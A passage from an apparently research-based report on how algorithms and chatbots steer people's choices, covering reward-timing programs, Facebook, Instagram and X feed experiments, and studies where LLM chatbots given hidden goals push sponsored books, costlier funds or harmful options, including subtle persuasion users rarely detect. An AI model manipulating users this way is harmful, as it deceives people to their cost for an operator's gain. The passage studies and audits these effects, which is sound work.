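The best result came from psychological intuition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a responsive program based on the idea that people like to find regularities. At first, every second press of the target button earned a reward, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If participants tried the other button, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. The 262 people who faced this program chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account, the idea came from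 colleagues who tried the team's fixed schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic.

Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition*, a press release about the competition, reports instead that the most effective schedule came from a quantitative model called CATIE. It seems to describe only the fixed schedules. Even among those, the margin was small. The intuitive team's best fixed schedule reached about 64 per cent, which was not significantly different from the winner's result.

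A program trained on data reached 70 per cent, almost the same as the 69.8 per cent reached by a few people with a good hunch. The experiments were separate, but they used the same rule and recruited from the same online marketplace, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The competition also gives a rare estimate of how much constant adjustment, the defining feature of a hypernudge, adds to a nudge. The better of the team's two responsive programs beat the best fixed schedule by between 3 and 8 percentage points. A schedule of rewards written in advance was enough to produce most of the shift away from 50 per cent.

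In *Learning to Lie*, a 2026 study, groups of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them. The assistant chose when to mislead them by using a model of how much they trusted it. It harmed the team both with a model based on existing research and with one built from data.

### Weaknesses that nobody specified

Dezfouli and colleagues provide good evidence that optimisation can find human weaknesses that nobody specified. They used one general method on three different tasks, and each time the designers supplied only the goal, the rules and records of behaviour. The programs also learned something specific to the kind of learner they faced. The program trained for humans got a Q-learning algorithm to choose the target option only 55.2 per cent of the time, and one trained for Q-learning got the simulated human to choose it only 58.1 per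 cent of the time.

It is less clear that the programs found anything new. Psychologists have long studied strong first impressions and the lasting effect of occasional rewards, and swindlers also use the kind of early generosity seen in the investment game. Dezfouli and colleagues leave the comparison between their programs' tactics and known biases to future research.

But even a familiar tactic can cause trouble. A company that trains software to increase purchases could end up exploiting its customers' habits without anyone there choosing to or knowing which habits they are. When a company tells a chatbot to promote a product, someone else could at least read that instruction. Here the only instruction would be to increase purchases, which sounds harmless.

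### How far this applies to real products

Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" and its implications "potentially quite staggering" in a statement from the Australian science agency CSIRO (2021), and both descriptions seem fair.

The laboratory tasks were unusually easy to control. Participants could learn about a button only by pressing it, and the program decided every result. A shop chooses which jackets to display, but it can't control whether one fits, and the customer can look elsewhere or ask a friend. The participants were also anonymous online workers playing for cents. In the button and investment tasks, they received 40 cents plus their winnings, so they had little reason to think about who was setting the rewards. The experiments therefore don't show how people behave when choosing a pension.

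In other ways, the laboratory made steering harder than it would be for a company. A company doesn't have to reward two options equally and can offer a discount on the one it prefers. A large platform can also experiment directly on millions of users, so it has less need for a simulated person. It can follow those users for years instead of 100 button presses.

Published results from live products show small gains. The closest parallel is *FAST-Q* (2025), which tested a program that picks challenges and rewards for players on the card-game platform RummyCircle. The program increased engagement by at least 1.8 per cent over one alternative learning method and 0.15 per cent over another. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports gains of 0.09 to 0.48 per cent from training Pinterest's recommender system to promote longer-term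 engagement.

Comparing these figures with the 20-point shift in the laboratory doesn't show that real systems hardly steer anyone. The RummyCircle test compared one optimised program with others, so it measures the latest improvement and not the total influence. The Netflix estimates come closer to measuring total influence because they used random recommendations as one comparison.

Pinterest also ran a test similar to the selfish version of the investment game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) reports that engineers removed the estimated value to users from the goal of a program that ranks advertisements, leaving only estimated revenue. Revenue rose, but user engagement generally fell. The choice of goal seems to matter at least as much on a live service as in the laboratory.

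People may also learn to resist. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports that an autonomous car in a driving simulation lost influence over other drivers as they met it repeatedly. That car relied on a fixed model of how drivers behave, whereas a system that kept learning might keep its influence. But people who know that a program is learning from them can mislead it. *Deep mechanism design*, a paper on using machine learning to design economic policies that benefit people, warns that participants might change their behaviour to sway the final policy.

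### Detecting a steering program

Most users will not know that a program is timing their rewards, so an outside check would be useful. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. The method fits a very small neural network to a person's record of choices and calculates where the person's preference would settle if the same event, such as an unrewarded press, kept happening.

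A steering program moved this resting point from −0.24 to +1.11 in the two-button task. If these values are log-odds, as the paper's units suggest, the chance of choosing one particular button rose from 44 to 75 per cent. An auditor could calculate the resting point for each user of a service and flag any that had moved outside the normal range.

The main difficulty is finding the normal range. In the laboratory, researchers can compare steered people with people who faced ordinary rewards, but a platform that optimises every user's feed may have no unsteered users to compare with. A person's behaviour can also drift because their tastes have changed or the product has improved. And the auditor would need detailed logs, which the company holds.

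George and colleagues also found that people's resting points before any steering predicted how susceptible they would be. The 36 per cent who resisted started out almost indifferent between the options. User logs could therefore help an auditor identify the users who most need protection, or help a company decide whom to target.

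## Social media feeds and political opinion

To find out whether a platform steers its users, an auditor needs to compare them with people whose feeds it doesn't rank. Social media makes this possible because a feed can show posts in chronological order instead. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that switching users from a ranked feed to a chronological one didn't change their political opinions, but an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, found that switching them from a chronological feed to a ranked one did.

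### Chronological and engagement-ranked feeds

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An engagement-ranked feed can also include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. For each post it might show, the software estimates how likely the user is to like it, share it or reply, combines these estimates into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Someone who follows a local newspaper would see a report it has just posted at the top of a chronological feed, but in a ranked feed they might first see a stranger's angry post from yesterday with 10,000 likes.

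In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would see in the algorithmic and chronological feeds in 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11 per cent of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 27 per cent in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27 per cent, compared with 22) and entertainment accounts (52 per cent, compared with 42).

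X made the algorithmic feed the default, and 76 per cent of participants were using it when the study began. Some no doubt preferred it, but the figure is poor evidence of what people would pick if X asked them, because defaults are the strongest kind of nudge and using the chronological feed required an active choice.

### Facebook's voting message and emotion experiment

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote. Most of them also saw photographs of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. One smaller group saw the reminder without the photographs, and another saw no reminder.

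UC San Diego, whose political scientist James Fowler led the study, reported that people were 0.39 per cent more likely to vote if their reminder showed their friends' faces, while the reminder without photographs had no effect. The researchers estimated that the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 as its influence spread between friends. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, which again found a significant increase in voting.

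The message favoured no party. But a platform could help one party by showing such a reminder mainly to that party's supporters, who would notice nothing unusual.

In the emotion experiment, published in 2014, researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for one week. Segelken and Shackford (2014) reported for Cornell University that people who saw fewer positive posts used more negative words in their own updates, while those who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words.

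The largest change was about one word in a thousand. The Society Pages, a sociology site, pointed out that such a large sample makes even very small differences statistically significant. The words people post are also an indirect measure of how they feel.

The public argument was mostly about consent. Facebook relied on the general data policy that users accept when they join, and did not tell them about the experiment or let them decline. The journal that published the study later issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014). No major platform appears to have admitted to a similar manipulation since, according to *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, a 2026 paper on voting reminders. The main feed experiments after 2014 used volunteers, which deals with the ethical complaint, though volunteers know they are being studied.

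### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let a team of outside academics design experiments on its Facebook and Instagram feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one experiment that moved some users to a chronological feed for three months and left the others on the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

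Without the ranking, people spent much less time on the platforms. What they saw also changed, and not always for the better. The team's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, gives the changes as percentages. Out of every 100 Facebook posts, they work out at roughly:

| | Usual ranking | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
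| Political posts | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2 | 1.8 |

None of this had a detectable effect on how far apart people were on political issues, how much they disliked the other party (affective polarisation) or how much they knew about politics. Two companion experiments on Facebook, one removing reshared posts and the other reducing posts from politically like-minded sources, did not change polarisation either.

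Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the studies showed there was little evidence that social media causes harmful affective polarisation. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, the academics who led the project, concluded only that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change political attitudes, and said they did not know why. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, offered two possible reasons in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*: political attitudes change slowly, and people who find a feed less engaging may turn to cable television or other websites, where they can find equally partisan material.

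Meta paid for the research but could not censor the findings. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later raised a more serious problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes altered the comparison group's feed in the middle of the experiment, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

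Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent after election day. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, the difference between the feeds would have been about 22 per cent without them. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the drop began nearly six weeks into the experiment.

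The criticism weakens one claim most, that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation. It matters less for the finding on attitudes, because people's attitudes hardly differed even though their feeds did. But for about half of the experiment, the comparison was with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. If the ordinary version shifts opinions by showing people more false news, the experiment could have missed that effect.

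### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's help. In July 2023 they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

Since participants had arrived with different settings, this amounted to two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, about half had to switch the algorithm on. Of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed, about half had to switch it off. The table shows the results in per cent:

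| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised Republican issues | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Unfavourable to Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved three opinions in a conservative direction, by between 4.7 and 7.4 percentage points. These were opinions about Republican issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and about Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to any of them, although that comparison involved three times as many people.

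Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' combined answers on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The average person who switched would therefore be more conservative than about 55 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift is small, but it came from a setting that most users never change.

Party identity and affective polarisation did not change in either direction, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small effects. People became more critical of Zelensky without becoming more likely to call themselves Republicans. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that deep political identities may take much longer to change than opinions about the news. The shift in opinion seemed to occur mainly among Republicans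 and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Users' opinions shifted in a conservative direction, as did the posts in their feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32 to 33 per cent. The algorithmic feed still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

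It is unclear why conservative posts gained more. Elon Musk had owned X for several months by then, and Gauthier and colleagues note that effects like these depend on an owner's preferences. They also cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the political shift may be a by-product of ranking for attention. If so, it could have happened without anyone at X intending it, just as the steering program in the button experiments exploited habits without being told which ones to target.

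### Why the influence may outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people had started to follow kept their opinions from moving back. By the end of the experiment, 11.7 per cent of those who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The difference was especially clear for the accounts of conservative activists, which the algorithm promoted.

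Following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed. The researchers examined what that feed would show and found that posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not. If the people who had switched it on had returned to the chronological feed, they would have kept seeing many of the accounts that the algorithm had introduced to them. Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

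The influence of social media feeds is hard to classify as manipulation. Users choose whom to follow, can see which accounts they follow and can unfollow them at any time, but they are less likely to remember which accounts they searched for and which ones the platform showed them.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinions. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed shared the account names needed to check whom they followed. The share who followed any conservative account rose by less than four percentage points, which seems too small to explain the whole shift, although people who already followed some may have added more. Opinions can also last without new posts to support them, because people seldom reconsider them.

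The experiment measured the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off in different groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry between the two effects remained after adjusting for such characteristics. But people who seek out a different setting may also want more control or react differently to what they see, and the researchers could not adjust for that.

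The table offers some further support, because the three groups that had used the algorithmic feed gave similar answers, while the group that stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. We would expect this pattern if seven weeks were enough for new users of the algorithm to become similar to old ones. It could also mean that the two kinds of user differed from the start.

### Reconciling the Meta and X results

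The Meta and X results are consistent with each other if ranking's influence on opinion lasts after the ranking stops. Switching the algorithm on measures its whole effect, but switching it off measures only the part that fades within weeks. On X, switching it on shifted opinion by 0.12 standard deviations, while switching it off had almost no effect. On Meta's platforms, Guess and colleagues could measure only the part that fades, because their participants had already been using ranked feeds before the experiment. Their result is therefore compatible with ranking having no influence, or with it having caused a lasting change in opinion before the experiment began.

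Experiments in which people stop using a platform provide a useful comparison, because they also cut people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In a 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

The results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both studies measured affective polarisation and found no effect on it. The X experiment found effects on opinions about current events, and some of those opinions had barely begun to form when Meta's users answered their surveys. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, for example, came more than a year later.

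About half of the posts in X's algorithmic feed were also political, compared with 13.5 per cent on Facebook, so a change in ranking on X could affect more political posts. Autumn 2020 was also the end of a presidential campaign, when most people had probably made up their minds. The search engine experiments, which found large effects, used undecided voters who mostly knew little about the candidates.

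The available evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Researchers could run a better test by giving new users a chronological feed, switching the algorithm on for a random half of them, and later switching it off for some of that half. The answer matters for regulation because European Union rules require the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Switching to that feed would do little to undo past influence if people keep following the same accounts.

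### Reranking hostile posts on X

Switching from one feed to another changes many things at once, including how much news, entertainment and politics people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only people's exposure to political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

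The team recruited Democrats and Republicans during the summer of 2024, and 1,256 of them completed the study. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed before it appeared on the screen. A large language model checked each political post for eight features, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days. Over the next week, it either moved hostile posts far down the feed or inserted extra ones. Each of these two changes had its own control group.

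Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with the control group, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). The team compares each one-week shift to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, but both intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller.

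One treatment reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent and the other increased it by only 23 per cent, yet the effects were about the same size. Adding a few hostile posts may do as much harm as removing most of them does good, or the estimates may be too imprecise to show a difference.

These results help explain why a chronological feed did not reduce polarisation on Facebook. That feed cut uncivil posts only from about 3% of posts to 2%, while hostile posts in the X feeds that Piccardi and colleagues studied fell from about 11% to 1%. The two teams used different definitions, but the change on X was clearly much larger. Reranking also moves down hostile posts from accounts the user follows, whereas a chronological feed would leave them in place.

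Hardly anyone recognised what had changed. When asked afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2 per cent of participants said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. This makes it less likely that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also means a platform could use the same method to make people more hostile to their opponents without their noticing. The treatments did not significantly affect how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts, so the change would probably not show up as a fall in engagement either.

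Outsiders can now run such tests without a platform's permission. Jenny Allen and Tucker, who had co-led the Meta project, welcomed this in a commentary in *Science*. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's CSMaP, summarises their concern that experiments on real feeds usually need the platform's cooperation, which it rarely gives. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, while many people read X on their phones.

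The study provides little evidence about how long the effects last. During the week, participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported about five points more. By the final survey, the day after the experiment ended, the effects on emotions were no longer significant. The change in feelings towards the other party remained, but the researchers did not measure it after that.

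## Chatbots that recommend products and investments

A shopping chatbot picks out a few products, describes each one and, unlike a social media feed, answers the customer's objections. In experiments, chatbots instructed to promote certain products changed people's choices far more than a high position in a list did. How much harm this does depends on what the chatbot promotes. Labels and disclosures have so far given people little protection.

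### What changes when the adviser talks

Advertisements on a search page have their own place, so shoppers can learn to scroll past them or install software that blocks them. The ranking, the seller's description and the customer reviews also come from different sources, so shoppers can check one against another. In a chat, a single program chooses, describes and compares the products. If a company sets it to favour a sponsor, the favouritism may be in the wording, such as a warm adjective for one product and a dull sentence about the next, which an ad blocker can't remove.

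*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes how a chatbot, unlike a ranked list, can ask customers what they want, use the answer in its sales pitch, suggest something more expensive and try a new argument if they refuse. In one example, a chatbot tells someone planning a weekend close to home that the local weather is unpredictable and that better destinations are a short flight away.

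Researchers tested this with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. Participants made a hypothetical choice between two products, and the researchers varied which one the assistant promoted. About 36 per cent of participants would have switched if the assistant had promoted the other product. The effect was weaker, but still present, among the 61 per cent who noticed the steering. People had little reason to resist because there were only two products and no money at stake, and the paper presents the experiment as a proof of concept.

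### Choosing an e-book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a more realistic task. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as "sponsored" without telling most participants.

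One group used an ordinary search page, which showed ten books at a time with two sponsored ones at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. For each search, the chatbot showed a row of five books that people could swipe through, with the sponsored book first.

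In the chat placement group, the chatbot described every book neutrally. In the persuasion group, it had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. Another group used the same persuasive chatbot, but received a warning that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those products. In the last group, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without their noticing.

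The table gives the results in per cent. For the detection score, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chat placement | 26.8 | 3.6 |
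| Chat persuasion | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7 | 9.5 |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. People using the search page did not pick one significantly more or less often than that. People using the chat picked one more often than chance, but not significantly more often than people using the search page. The chat therefore gave the sponsor hardly any advantage by itself. When the model was instructed to persuade, the share choosing a sponsored book more than doubled, with no significant difference among the five models.

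Salvi and colleagues found that nearly all descriptions of sponsored books in the persuasion group used superlatives or emotional language, and that they were 67 words longer on average than descriptions of the other books. The models also often linked the sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes. They rarely included outright falsehoods, such as an invented award.

People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the alternatives or given them flat, perfunctory descriptions. Praise was a weaker predictor. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the chatbot may have used them more with people who were already easier to persuade.

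Only 22.3 per cent of the persuasion group reported any bias, but those who did could usually identify the books the chatbot had promoted. Concealing the steering made it harder to spot, but the subtle chatbot had only about half the effect of the unrestrained one, measured as the increase over the 20 per cent expected by chance. A company that worried about being caught would therefore have to give up much of the benefit of steering.

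The researchers asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which made persuasion easier. But the sponsored books were random, which made persuasion harder than it would be for real advertisers, who would match products to customers.

### Whether the readers lost anything

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. If the chatbot had pushed people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar.

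The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the chat placement group. It barely changed in the search group. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so a fall of 5 points means roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds.

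This result complicates any claim that the chatbot harmed its users, but it is roughly what we would expect from the study's design. The sponsored book was picked at random from five that matched the participant's request, so on average it was as suitable as the other four. Someone steered from one suitable book to another has not lost much. A shop, however, would sponsor whatever earned it the most money, which might suit the customer less.

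The dollar test may also miss some harm. Participants had not read the book, so they still had to judge it partly by the chatbot's description, which often included claims that the catalogue did not support. Most of them also preferred one dollar to a book, though the catalogue's average price was $7.40, so many probably didn't care much which book they got. To measure harm properly, researchers need a choice in which one option is worse for everybody.

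### A fund that was always worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave participants such a choice in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants first decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged fees of 2 units per payment and 9 per cent of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3 per cent.

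If x is the amount paid in each period, β the charge on each payment and α the share taken at the end, the final value is proportional to

(x − β)(1 − α).

The index multiplies this amount by the same number for both providers, so the better provider is the same whether the market rises or falls, and a customer's appetite for risk can't justify choosing the other. For someone paying in 100 units, the formula gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 for A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 for B. For someone paying in 40, it gives 34.6 for A and 33.0 for B. Provider B is better from 67 units upwards, and A is better below that.

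The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, had information on the investor's payment and both sets of fees. The researchers told it to promote one provider, chosen at random, but suggested no arguments or tactics. When they asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it answered correctly 99 per cent of the time.

Other investors got advice from a person, either an ordinary participant or someone who reported working as a financial adviser. These human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they were promoting. Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better provider. The table shows the percentage who did so with each kind of adviser:

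| | Adviser promoted the better provider | Adviser promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Financial adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 |

Nearly two-thirds of investors chose the worse provider when the chatbot promoted it, compared with just over a third of those without advice. When the chatbot promoted the better provider, it prevented most of the mistakes that investors made without advice. On these figures, investors do better with the neutrally presented chatbot than without advice if it recommends the better provider more than about 55 per cent of the time. An honest chatbot that was right 99 per cent of the time would help them a great deal.

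The chatbots clearly persuaded more people than the ordinary participants did. Their lead over professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional. When promoting the worse provider, professionals did almost as well as the chatbots, and the difference was not statistically significant.

It is also unclear why the chatbots were more persuasive. Investors sent chatbots and human advisers about the same number of messages, most often just one, and both kinds of adviser mainly discussed fees. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbots' conversations as more persuasive without being told which were which, and its ratings accounted for much of the gap, but this does little to explain what made those conversations persuasive. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and may have assumed that a machine would be better at arithmetic.

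Greater financial knowledge did not offer much protection. People who invested at least 67 units scored higher on financial literacy, and 87.7 per cent of them chose the better provider without advice. When a chatbot promoted the worse one, only about 48 per cent did. Some people in this group may not have calculated which provider was better, and instead picked the one with the lower percentage fee, which is the fee investors usually hear about. That rule gave them the right answer, but it gives the wrong one for people who invested less, of whom only 28.1 per cent chose correctly without advice. Chatbots promoting the better provider raised this to between 74 and 86 per cent.

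Given the odds of the index rising or falling, choosing the worse provider cost an investor less than 10 pence on average, so few people had a strong reason to check the advice. Real savers would have more reason to check, but those who didn't would lose far more, because small differences in fees compound over decades.

### Ordinary chatbots and those told to steer

The persuasive chatbots in both studies had instructions to promote something. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, also tested chatbots without such instructions. They gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others got help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive clothes.

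People who used any of the chatbots spent more than those who searched for themselves. The customised version led to the largest increase, more than one euro on average. The clothes chatbot users bought had no better user ratings. They also trusted the chatbots less than the search group trusted ordinary search, so the extra spending did not come from greater trust.

Zac and Gal attribute part of the increase to which products people saw. Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers, while the chatbots tended to suggest established brands, which often cost more. ChatGPT and Gemini did this without being told to. The customised version also argued for spending more, telling one participant looking for a black T-shirt that a slightly more expensive one would last longer and might save money in the long run.

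That may have been true. Average star ratings are a poor measure of how long a T-shirt lasts, and they can be influenced, so the experiment does not prove that the extra money was wasted. But it suggests that a chatbot can affect spending even without a sponsor, just because its suggestions differ from those of a shop's search engine.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, compared a neutral assistant with two manipulative ones, all based on GPT-4o. The 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. For each, they rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The harmful fitness trackers, for example, were one that looked like a scam, one that cost more than the budget and one with a subscription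 that would exceed the budget over time.

Both manipulative assistants had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and one of them also had a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people's preference moved to a harmful option, in per cent of cases:

| | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 28.3 | 12.8 |
| Hidden goal | 61.4 | 42.3 |
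| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6 | 41.5 |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 35.8 per cent, for purchases with the neutral assistant, which would make the gap smaller but still large. The list of tactics did not raise these rates. As in the investment experiment, giving the model a goal was enough. Much the same was true of the steering program in the button experiments, although the chatbot's designers stated explicitly which option to promote.

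Participants made hypothetical choices about what would suit an invented customer, so these percentages don't predict how many people would buy from a scam. Some people also moved to a bad option after an honest conversation with the neutral assistant. But the neutral assistant moved people to the good purchase in 31.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent for the manipulative assistants. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful too.

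A line or two of instructions can make an ordinary commercial model persuasive. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test of 23 leading models in which most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge from the company operating the chatbot. The persuasive behaviour therefore depends more on the company's instructions, which customers normally can't see, than on which model it uses.

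### Why labels and disclosures did so little

In the e-book experiment, the share choosing a sponsored book was 61.2 per cent without labels and a warning and 55.5 per cent with them, a difference that could have arisen by chance. Labels may still help, because Salvi and colleagues planned the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points and could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The group with labels also took part about two weeks after the group without them, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment.

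The labelled group's low detection score, 35.1 per cent, is also hard to interpret. Someone could have seen every label and still answered that the chatbot was not biased, because it had been open about its sponsors. So the score doesn't show that two-thirds of people missed the labels.

The investment experiment is a stricter test because nobody could have a good reason to prefer the worse provider. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this knowledge to make people more sceptical, but it had no detectable effect. About 65 per cent still chose the worse provider when the chatbot promoted it.

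The disclosure was rather weak, however. Investors did not learn how large the bonus was or which provider would trigger it. Because the researchers chose the promoted provider at random, the bank's interest matched the investor's about half the time, so investors could not tell from the disclosure whether the advice was bad. They needed to compare the fees to find out, which was the task they wanted help with.

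Warnings worked better in the search engine experiments, where they cut the shift in voters' preferences by almost half or more. A voter who distrusts the first search result can open one written by somebody else, whereas the same chatbot describes all five books a reader can choose from. The label marks the book that the chatbot praises but not the caveats and dull descriptions it attaches to the others, even though these tactics were the most closely linked to sponsored choices.

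If that explanation is right, changing the form of the answer should help more than adding a label. *Just Ask for a Table* offers some support for this. A short request for a table reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. A table gives every option the same columns, which makes it harder to neglect the unsponsored ones. However, the test measured recommendations, not purchases, and the request helps only users who think to make it.

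Greubel and colleagues propose a check that does not depend on the customer. If two products offer the same benefits and one always pays less, a firm should not recommend the worse one unless it can document a reason specific to that client. This would work for index funds, where a regulator can calculate which product is worse, but not for novels.

### Advertising in commercial chatbots in late 2026

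Advertising in chatbots is already a large business. In October 2026, just over eight months after launching ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that they were available in 89 countries, that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and that over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). OpenAI also reported that by the end of August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026).

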